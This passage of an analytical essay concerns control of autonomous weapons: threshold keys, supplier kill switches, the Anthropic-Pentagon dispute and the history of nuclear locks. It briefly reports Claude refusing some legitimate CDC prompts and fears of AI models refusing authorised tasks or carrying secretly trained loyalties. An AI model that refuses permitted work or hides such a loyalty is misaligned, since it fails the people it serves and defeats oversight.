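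Even if some holders are outsiders, any three who can reprogram the boats could conspire to make the boats obey only them. Forethought warns against training AI systems to defer completely to a committee, because the committee could then stage a coup. A supreme court couldn't do this today, because officials and soldiers would ignore it if it claimed to run the government. But boats that accept any order with three valid signatures would obey the conspirators. The holders of the recovery shares should therefore have no power to order attacks, and the commander who orders attacks should not be able to change the software.

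### Deadlock

Shamir noted that giving each member of a group a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". If k of n holders must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can prevent action. One holder can block a three-of-three scheme, two can block a two-of-three scheme, and three can block a three-of-five scheme. Shamir suggested threshold schemes for mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests, a description that fits a navy and a ministry during a crisis.

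If the holders deadlock, the boats stay where they are, whether at sea or in port. Suppose a ceasefire begins at midnight, the ministry wants to stop the fleet, and the navy refuses. The inspectorate then decides, although its staff may have less expertise in ceasefires than in software. If the authorisation expires unless renewed, those who want to keep the boats at sea have to collect the signatures, instead of those who want to stop them.

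A holder whose signature is required can also ask for something in return. A minister might agree to release the boats only if the navy dropped its objections to a budget cut. This is harder when any three of five holders can sign than when all must, because the navy can go to another holder.

The law could break some deadlocks by letting one holder stop the whole fleet for an hour while the others decide. This would be useful if the boats were about to attack a port full of refugees. But an enemy who stole that key could leave the coast unguarded for an hour, which may be long enough for a landing. A navy facing an invasion should probably not allow this, but one that patrols for smugglers could accept the risk.

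### When key holders die

In April 2010 an aircraft carrying Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński, crashed near Smolensk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board. The dead included the chief of the general staff, the commanders of the army, navy and air force, a deputy defence minister and three deputy speakers of parliament. If Poland had divided the keys to a fleet of autonomous weapons among those offices, and each holder had kept their share personally, one accident could have destroyed most of the shares.

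After one such death, a two-of-three scheme needs both surviving holders, and its chance of working falls from 97.2% to 81%. After a second death, it cannot work at all. A three-of-five scheme's chance of working falls to 94.8% after one death and 72.9% after two.

Each office can give a deputy a copy of its share. Duplicate shares count only once in Shamir's scheme, so a minister and deputy together have no more power than the minister alone. Giving the deputy a new share would let one ministry act as two holders. Extra copies do increase the risk of theft. The deputy should work in a different building from the minister and travel on a different aircraft. The law must also name successors in advance, because a dispute over who is acting minister might not be settled in time.

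The boats should not lower the threshold automatically when a holder stops responding. A boat can't detect whether the holder has died or the radio is jammed, and such a rule would give an enemy a reason to silence the holders one by one. Stopping a single boat already takes only one holder, so that threshold can't be lowered. For recovery, the threshold should stay the same until the surviving holders have appointed a replacement. They can issue a new share without changing the others, provided enough of them remain to meet the threshold.

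### One vault or several

Shamir accepted that a key is most secure in a single, well-guarded location, but he objected that a computer breakdown, a sudden death or an act of sabotage could then make it inaccessible. Copying the key protects against loss but makes theft easier. Splitting it into shares protects against both, up to a point. If any three of five shares are enough to use the key, the holders can still act after losing two, and a thief would have to steal three.

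Thieves could also collect shares over time. Suppose each share in a two-of-three scheme has a 1% chance of being stolen in any month, and nobody notices the thefts. Over five years, there is about a 43% chance that thieves end up with at least two. Shamir proposed replacing the shares regularly while keeping the secret the same, by drawing a new line through the same point on the axis. Old and new shares don't fit together, so if the shares were replaced monthly, a thief would have to steal two in the same month. The chance of that happening over five years is about 1.8%. Monthly replacement would also show, before an emergency, whether every holder still had a working share.

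Dividing a key does not help if a complete copy exists elsewhere. The office that splits the key has seen all of it, unless the holders create it jointly, as one of the schemes by Wright and colleagues allows. Engineers may also keep a backup in case the holders lose too many shares. This is convenient, but the backup's guards can then use the key alone, which makes them more powerful than any of the official holders.

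A private supplier may also hold information that can compromise a government's keys. In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, an American firm whose electronic tokens produced login codes for companies and governments, and took information about the tokens. RSA later confirmed that someone had used that information in an attack on the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace customers' tokens. A navy could divide its keys among five offices and still be exposed if the manufacturer of the key cards had kept a record of what was on them.

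## Keys held by suppliers and foreign governments

A navy buys more than key cards from private firms. Suppose a foreign company built the navy's 40 patrol boats, writes their software, runs the online service that plans their patrols, and makes a fuel pump that no other firm makes. Even if the navy has generated its own keys and divided them among five loyal offices, the company could still put the boats out of action. The company's government could do the same by banning exports to the navy's country.

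The most direct method is an off switch, meaning a command or hidden code that stops the weapon. A supplier can also withdraw its support, which usually takes longer to work.

| What the supplier withholds | Effect on the patrol boats | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | The control room can't plan patrols or analyse what the boats record | At once |
| Licence | Software that checks for a valid licence won't start | When the licence expires |
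| Mission data | The boats misidentify new enemy ships and radars | When the enemy changes its equipment |
| Updates | Known security flaws stay open | When an intruder exploits one |
| Spare parts | Broken boats stay in port | Over months or years |

A licence that lapses is an expiring authorisation under another name, with the supplier as the key holder.

An off switch can look like a fault. In December 2023 Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group, said it had found code that immobilised trains made by the Polish firm Newag after they had stood in a competitor's workshop. The mechanics couldn't work out why the trains wouldn't start. Newag denied installing the code.

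Withdrawal of support leaves the owner more time. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and lost access to American parts afterwards. It kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own. For the patrol boats, suppose that the pump fails on 5% of working boats each month. With no spares, the number still working after t months is about

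40 × 0.95ᵗ

That leaves 29 boats after six months, 22 after a year and 12 after two years. A stock of 24 pumps would keep all 40 going for about a year, since two fail in a typical month. Threshold schemes and signatures don't help here, because the supplier isn't sending the boats any command.

Suppliers sometimes withdraw services openly, without needing a hidden switch. In September 2025 Microsoft relied on its terms of service to cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

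### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns Claude, a language model made by Amodei's company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. Both sides had to explain in court what a supplier can do to military software after delivering it, although the case is not about a weapon's shutdown credentials.

Judge Rita Lin set out the agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version of Claude called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

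These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the military used the model. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company argued that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

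On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

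Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote a memo accusing Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He warned that the company might disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could not access, change or disable the model once it was running in classified systems. The company said it could influence Claude only before deployment, and that the government tested every version before using it. It also argued that a saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet.

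By August nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked a back door, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The remaining dispute was about trust, with government lawyers arguing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

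On this evidence, Anthropic had nothing like a shutdown key to the Claude models already in military use, but it did have power over what the next version would agree to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin found no sign that the refusals were malicious, but a refusal at the wrong moment could endanger a military operation whatever the reason.

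### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused one of the two supply-chain laws. She rejected a separation-of-powers claim and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The government seemed likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

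The designation under the other law went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend it while the case continued, citing an active military conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law's application depended on what the company did.

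Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin saw no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Katsas thought the restrictions that the company openly builds in were enough, regardless of motive. If his reading stands, any supplier whose product refuses certain tasks could face the same treatment, even if the manual describes every refusal.

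On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, though the September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

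### Veto or safety limit

The government has a good argument that does not depend on back doors. Voters choose a government to run the armed forces, and they can't dismiss a supplier. If the patrol-boat company's contract prohibited "offensive patrols", a squadron commander might have to ask a foreign firm's lawyers whether he could escort a troopship. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses.

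Anthropic can reply that a manufacturer knows where its product fails, and that stating those limits, as a crane maker states a maximum load, is not seeking a veto over operations. Amodei has maintained that his limits concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A requirement that use be "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite some of the rules itself, including Directive 3000.09.

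Unlike an off switch, a limit in a contract is visible to the buyer before signing, so the buyer can go elsewhere. That choice helps little if nobody else sells a comparable product. The American military faced losing Claude with no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate it, according to *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by techUK.

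A fair rule might allow suppliers to refuse a sale or set limits before delivery, but not to add new limits to a system already in use. The Pentagon would then have to accept Anthropic's two limits or buy from someone else. Anthropic would have to keep to its original terms even if it later found a dangerous fault, though it could still warn the Pentagon.

### The F-35

European governments had similar worries about the American F-35 fighter. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, politicians asked whether it could also ground their jets. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, imagined the United States threatening to disable Danish weapons to get Greenland. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, told the newspaper *Bild* that the F-35's "kill switch" was more than a rumour. He offered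 no proof and added that withholding the mission planning system would be an easier way to ground the aircraft.

The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it delivered everything customers needed to sustain their aircraft. Switzerland's defence ministry denied that anyone could block its F-35s remotely, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

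In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, a junior defence minister in the Netherlands, said on a podcast that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, but he didn't explain how. Even if Dutch engineers could install their own software, the jets would still need American parts.

Nobody has published evidence that the F-35 has a kill switch. Most customers can't rule it out because they have never seen the complete source code. Their dependence on American support, however, is documented. The F-35 uses mission data files to recognise enemy radars, and specialists prepare these files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Britain and Australia have their own laboratory, but it is on the same base. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon also owns the shared pool of spare parts. An ally that lost this support could still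 fly its F-35s at first, but it could fly fewer each month, and their data on the enemy would become increasingly outdated.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A communications company can decide where a weapon works. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. It steered them through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and they lost their connection near the coast. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off the coverage. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the coverage had never been on there and that Musk had refused an urgent request to extend it.

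Musk did cut existing coverage later that month, Reuters reported in July 2025. According to its investigation, he ordered a shutdown in areas including part of the Kherson region while Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to encircle Russian troops. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had said publicly that it was taking steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

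Musk said he feared the attack on Sevastopol would escalate the war. He may have been right to worry, but he was not accountable to voters in Ukraine or the United States for the decision.

If the patrol boats depended on one such service, its owner would in effect have a key without holding any credential. Cutting the link would affect the boats just as enemy jamming would. The navy therefore needs a second link from a company that answers to a different government, or its own radio that can carry at least the stop command.

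### Software the navy can replace

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose treating a supplier's AI model as a replaceable part. Several models may analyse data or suggest options, but state-owned software selects which model to use, applies the rules and sends important decisions to a person. The state also chooses when to update, keeps old versions to fall back on, and has a reduced mode ready in case a model becomes unavailable. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

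On the patrol boats, this would mean buying the model that identifies ships separately from the software that enforces patrol boundaries. If the supplier withdrew the model, the navy could install another or send the boats out as unarmed lookouts. Wei and Shu have not tested their design, and they keep its inner workings proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well it would work.

Replacing a model is also slow. A new one makes different mistakes, so engineers have to test it and lawyers may have to review it. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though that software mostly didn't aim weapons.

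Buying from several suppliers helps only if one can do another's job. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the others. If a navy buys interchangeable boats from two firms, the chance of losing both suppliers that year is 0.25% (0.05²). If every boat needs a hull from one firm and software from another, the chance of losing at least one supplier is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). Two interchangeable suppliers in the same country may be little better than one, because a single export ban would stop both.

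### Escrow and national keys

In an escrow arrangement, the supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the system. For an AI system, the deposit should also include the trained model, the test data and the tools needed to build the software. The buyer should occasionally build a working copy from the deposit, or it may discover in a crisis that a file is missing. The third party should be outside the supplier's country, since a government that bans exports could also forbid the release.

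Suppliers resist sharing source code because it may be their most valuable property. Britain fought for access to the F-35's technology, and in 2006 President George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, agreed that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft. Three years later a programme official told Reuters that no partner country would get the source code.

A navy has a better chance of controlling its own keys. It should generate them in its own building and erase any that the manufacturer installed. When the supplier issues an update, the navy can check the supplier's signature ashore, test the software and then sign it with a national key, the only one the boats accept. The supplier then can't change the boats' software without the navy's knowledge. If the supplier withdraws, the navy can still sign its own software fixes.

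The equipment that generates the keys must be trustworthy too. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence owned it. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the machines had been rigged so the agencies could read customers' messages. National keys also don't protect against hidden code that bypasses them, such as a loyalty secretly trained into an AI system, so the navy needs its own testers.

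### Off switches in exported arms

An exporter may have good reason to want a key, because an enemy can capture the weapons it supplies. When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, it seized large quantities of American equipment from the Iraqi army and used it in later attacks. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Scientific American* that year for building remote kill switches into such weapons. American troops leaving Kabul in August 2021 had to disable 73 aircraft by hand so that the Taliban couldn't fly them.

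Remote locks have worked on captured equipment. In 2022 Russian troops looted John Deere farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, CNN reported, and someone locked the machines remotely after they reached Chechnya. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine began requiring users to register Starlink terminals in Ukraine, which cut off many terminals that Russian troops had obtained. Ukrainian units that failed to register also risked losing their connection.

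A buyer still has good reason to hesitate. The exporter could use the switch to force concessions in an unrelated quarrel, as Jarlov feared over Greenland. A thief who stole the exporter's master key could disable the weapon in every country that had bought it. The buyer's enemies might also attack sooner if they thought the exporter would switch off the buyer's weapons in a war. The United States keeps control of the nuclear warheads it bases in allied states, but it has not sold those warheads to the allies. A buyer of patrol boats can look for a seller that doesn't insist on a switch, and an exporter that loses the sale has no influence over how the other seller's boats behave.

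Requiring the buyer to renew each weapon's authorisation regularly would give the exporter most of the protection it wants against the use of captured weapons, without the exporter holding a key. If an enemy captured an autonomous boat, the buyer's navy would stop renewing its authorisation and the boat would soon be useless, at least until the enemy's engineers replaced its electronics. This protection fails if the enemy captures the office that issues the renewals, as the Taliban captured Afghanistan's ministries. A buyer that fears such a collapse could keep the renewal key in an embassy abroad.

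It doesn't help when the buyer itself misuses the weapons, for example by sending the boats to fire on refugees. An off switch would stop the killing fastest, but a buyer planning such an attack is the least likely to accept one. The exporter can always stop sending parts and updates, which may restrain a government during a long campaign but will come too late to protect the refugees already under attack.

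## What the custody of nuclear weapons shows

Governments have argued about who should hold nuclear weapons since 1945, longer than they have about any other weapon fitted with locks. Most of the evidence comes from the United States because its record is the most open.

### Civilian custody, 1946 to 1967

On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, an American general signed a receipt for the bomb's plutonium, transferring it from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army.

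In 1946, Congress took custody of atomic weapons away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for developing, making and keeping them. Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help run the commission. Supporters of the Act thought that scientists would work more willingly for civilians, and that civilians answerable to the president should control such a powerful weapon. But the Act also let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces, and over 20 years presidents transferred all of them.

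The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) sets out the military's objections. Officers wanted the bombs at hand in an emergency. They said that crews could not rely on weapons they had never handled, and that confusion was likely to spoil a task "controlled by two masters". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that scientists needed access to improve them.

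After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, President Harry Truman sent bombers to Europe, but their atomic bombs stayed in the United States. In July his defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Truman refused, calling custody "the proper function of the civil authorities".

By 1950 the civilian custodians had little physical control over the weapons. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had 11 employees, while the armed forces had about 500 people, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. The civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from taking the bombs, but they could have raised the alarm. Bradbury's technical objection was also out of date, because soldiers were now doing the work he had thought they could not do.

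| Year | Change | What the commission still held |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Congress gives the commission custody | Everything |
| 1950 | Truman sends bombs without their nuclear parts to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers | All the nuclear parts |
| 1951 | Truman transfers a small number of nuclear parts | Most of the nuclear parts |
| 1955 | President Dwight Eisenhower keeps weapons above 600 kilotons under the commission, even at military bases and on ships | The largest weapons and a reserve |
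| 1959 | Eisenhower transfers all weapons deployed with the forces | A reserve |
| 1967 | President Lyndon Johnson transfers the rest | Nothing |

Under the 1955 rule, the commission needed custodians on warships. It tried sending civilians, found this impractical, and in 1956 began appointing the ships' own captains. A captain then answered to the commission for keeping a bomb and to the Navy for using it. If the ministry asked the patrol-boat squadron's commander to look after its shutdown key, he would be in much the same position, and the key would not restrain anyone.

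A 1956 agreement allowed certain senior military commanders to end civilian custody by declaring a defence emergency. The commission's custodians would then hand over every finished weapon without waiting for the president's specific approval. A 1960 revision left the decision to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or higher authority.

By 1966 the commission was due to keep only 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the stockpile, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up. This would save only 36 jobs and $293,000 a year, so money can hardly have decided the matter. A better explanation, given in the Pentagon's history, is that many warheads were now on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes.

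That history comes from the department that won the argument, but the commission's own summary is no more favorable to the commission. The summary, which White House aide Samuel Belk forwarded in his 1961 *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*, has a section headed "Breakdown of AEC Custody" and says the commission made no concerted effort to insist on civilian control after the spring of 1956.

Separate custodians remained in a few places. The National Guard, the part-time force organised by the American states, ran more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Its members could not have custody of nuclear warheads because the Defense Department did not employ them. As late as January 1969, each Guard site with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles had a federal detachment that controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. The Guard unit could therefore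 fire a missile but could not arm its warhead without the detachment.

### Always and never

Peter Feaver, whose theory of officers who shirk supports giving a ministry a key, also described the basic problem of controlling nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when the rightful authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. He called this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that serve one aim harm the other. For example, a bomb loaded on an aircraft is ready sooner than one in a vault, but a rogue pilot could take off with it.

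Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third demand, for much stricter civilian control than ordinary weapons need. Strict control can make the other two demands harder to meet. If only the president can order an attack, an enemy may be able to prevent one by killing the president.

American presidents dealt with this partly by giving some commanders permission in advance to launch nuclear weapons under set conditions. Up to seven senior commanders had this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Feaver and Geers point out that it would have been useless if the weapons had needed a code from Washington, because it was meant for a war in which Washington could no longer be reached. Each commander therefore had to have everything needed to give a valid order, and the people below him would have had no way to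 tell if he gave an invalid one.

For the patrol boats, a failed shutdown violates the "always" requirement and a wrongful one violates the "never" requirement. A locked bomb stays idle when a message is lost, whereas a runaway boat keeps attacking. If 10% of messages fail to arrive, the bomb stays locked in 10% of the cases in which the president orders its use, and the boat keeps attacking in 10% of the cases in which someone orders it to stop. An expiring authorisation makes the boat more like the bomb, because the boat eventually stops if no message renews the authorisation.

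### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code released by higher authority. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, signed by President John F. Kennedy in 1962, ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American units.

An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, describes the first versions. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. For some bombs that were hard to convert, technicians would put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug and keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for a few soldiers to fire near the front line, would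 get no lock under this plan.

Kennedy had reason to start in Europe because the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces there, and American law required it to keep control of them. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who toured NATO bases with members of Congress in 1960, later recalled seeing German aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American soldier. A coded lock would make it much harder for an ally to use a bomb after overpowering the soldier.

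Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop a disturbed individual from using the weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- make the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

He thought the locks would probably be decisive against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He wanted further research into weapons that destroyed themselves when tampered with, to guard against thieves who had time to work around the lock. A lock on a captured patrol boat would likewise delay the captors, for a time that depends on how well the designers have protected the wiring behind it.

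Kennedy chose the widest of five options. Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. By March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

The memo left open who would hold the code. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could, even the American officer guarding the weapon. In a crisis, someone higher up could release the code to that officer, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been before the lock. A lock creates civilian control only if civilians keep the code, but it lets them exercise that control from a distance, which the commission's 11 employees at Baker could not do.

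Later locks reportedly disable themselves after a limited number of wrong codes, and specialists must then reset or repair them. The exact limits are secret. Without a limit, a machine that tried one code a second would get through all million possible six-digit codes in less than 12 days. If the lock allowed only ten attempts, a thief's chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 100,000.

Such a limit would be a mistake on boat 17. A thief has to get hold of a bomb to try codes on it, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can send codes to a boat. An enemy could lock out the ministry by sending ten wrong codes to each of the 40 boats. Digital signatures are far too long to guess, so a boat that uses them can ignore invalid ones and still accept a valid one later.

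### Eight zeros

The locks ordered in 1962 did not cover Minuteman, an American missile kept in underground silos. *Permissive link for Minuteman*, a US Department of Defense memo from August 1963, put off a decision until a feasibility study was ready. The missiles later got a panel for an unlocking code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command at Princeton, said that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

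In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with passages from Air Force manuals. According to the June 1973 edition, the switches for the code would normally be set to eight zeros. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on the same panel but none for entering a code. A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the March 1978 edition.

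Blair also quoted a declassified history by Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. In 1977 the command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift. To prevent the other from launching missiles alone, it had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code. Crews would instead receive the code with the order to fire.

The Air Force's denial may be narrowly true, for instance if it regards eight zeros as the switches' resting position rather than a code. But the command's history, as Blair quotes it, supports his main claim that before 1977 crews had whatever they needed to unlock the missiles. The rule that two people had to act together was still a safeguard, though Blair says crews had long broken it by sleeping on duty.

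Blair's account of the motive has less support. In an earlier column, quoted in the LessWrong post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, he said the command had chosen zeros to get around a safeguard that Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, considered essential. When Blair told him years later, McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair is the post's only source for the conversation and the motive.

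If Blair was right, a civilian who had personally insisted on the locks did not know how the armed forces had set them. An inspector could have found out by making the missile safe, entering a wrong code and checking whether the system rejected it. A ministry with a key to the patrol boats should run a similar test. It should send one boat a stop order signed with the wrong key, which the boat should ignore, and then a genuine one, which it should obey. It should repeat the test after every software update.

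The US Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* says the codes for today's Minuteman missiles come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command. The launch crews therefore depend on other organisations for the codes, but both belong to the Defense Department.

### Britain, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan

Slocombe (2006), a former senior civilian official in the Pentagon, writes in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that in every country about which anything is known, only the most senior political leaders can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The physical arrangements differ much more between countries than the legal rule does, and outsiders know about them largely from journalists, retired officials and foreign analysts.

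A British defence minister, Lord Coaker, confirmed that only the prime minister can authorise the use of Britain's nuclear weapons but declined to discuss the details, the UK Defence Journal reported. The BBC reported in 2007 that the crews of British missile submarines could launch without a code from ashore. Naval officials had resisted locks in the 1960s, partly because they thought it insulting to imply that senior officers might disobey orders. The captain cannot launch alone because several crew members must take part. Each prime minister also writes a letter, kept in a safe on board, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

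This arrangement makes sense for a submarine that must be able to retaliate after London has been destroyed. Britain relies on the crew to prevent unauthorised use of the weapons. The 40 patrol boats have no crew on board to refuse an order, so the British example is no reason for a navy to leave out the lock.

According to some Western accounts, the Soviet security service guarded nuclear warheads separately from the forces that would fire them in the early Cold War. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate later took custody and still looks after Russia's warheads. Its staff are soldiers but do not belong to the missile, naval or air units that would use the weapons. This arrangement is closer to the separate safety staff of an American missile range than to civilian control.

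A separate custodian of nuclear weapons is a check against a coup only if it does not join the coup. In August 1991 the head of the Soviet security service and the defence minister both joined the coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters cut him off at his holiday house in Crimea. Dividing custody between their two organisations would not have protected him that week.

India reportedly went further by storing its weapons in pieces. Civilian scientists at the atomic energy department kept the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation kept the other warhead parts, and the armed forces kept the missiles and aircraft. Nobody could use a bomb unless all three cooperated, so this was in effect a physical threshold scheme. The separation becomes harder to maintain as India's forces change. A submarine on patrol cannot wait for scientists to bring the core, and India announced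 its first such patrol in 2018. Some newer Indian missiles also travel in sealed containers, which may make it hard to store the warhead separately. American civilians lost custody of nuclear weapons under similar pressure.

Pakistan's prime minister chairs the authority that decides on nuclear use, but a largely military organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the arsenal day to day. Pakistani officials have said that their weapons have coded locks and that no one person can operate them. In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create a nuclear command led by an army officer. Locks controlled by the army may well stop a rogue colonel, but they would not stop the army's leaders from using the weapons against the prime minister's wishes.

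Pakistan's locks bind individuals but not the military as a whole, which is the limit that Patell and Guest noted in *Demonstrating Restraint*. In the Minuteman dispute, if Blair was right, the code had the same limit because the organisation it was supposed to restrain had set it.

Patell and Guest also discuss another kind of lock, which would let a weapon fire only in response to an enemy's aggression. It would constrain the whole military, since officers would have no code to obtain. They regard the idea as speculative. The weapon's sensors would have to recognise aggression correctly, because a boat that misidentified a trawler as an attacker would unlock itself.

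### How far the comparison holds

Small numbers made nuclear weapons easier to control only at first. Truman was shocked to learn in April 1947 that the United States had about 13. By May 1965 it had more than 5,900 in Western Europe alone, as McNamara told NATO ministers. Civilian custodians could watch a few storage sites, but not thousands of weapons at hundreds of sites around the world. Those weapons could be fitted with coded locks instead.

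Cheap autonomous weapons may be too numerous even for locks. If a secure receiver costs $5,000, it would add 0.5% to the price of a $1 million patrol boat but cost ten times as much as a $500 drone. A navy could reasonably fit one to every boat, but for small drones an army may have to rely on a short battery life, a fixed area and a timer.

Nuclear weapons also spend almost all their time in storage or on alert. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, so a lock that takes several minutes to open causes little trouble from day to day. The patrol boats work every night. If a lock stops them by mistake once a month, the squadron's commander will soon ask to have it removed, citing the failed patrols.

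Slocombe thinks civilians have also found it easier to argue with officers about nuclear weapons because nobody has combat experience with them that generals could appeal to. But the squadron's officers will have watched the boats for hundreds of nights, while the ministry's staff may have seen only exercises. Feaver and Geers find a similar difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. The American military prepared for a nuclear war it never fought, while cyberattacks on the United States hardly ever stop.

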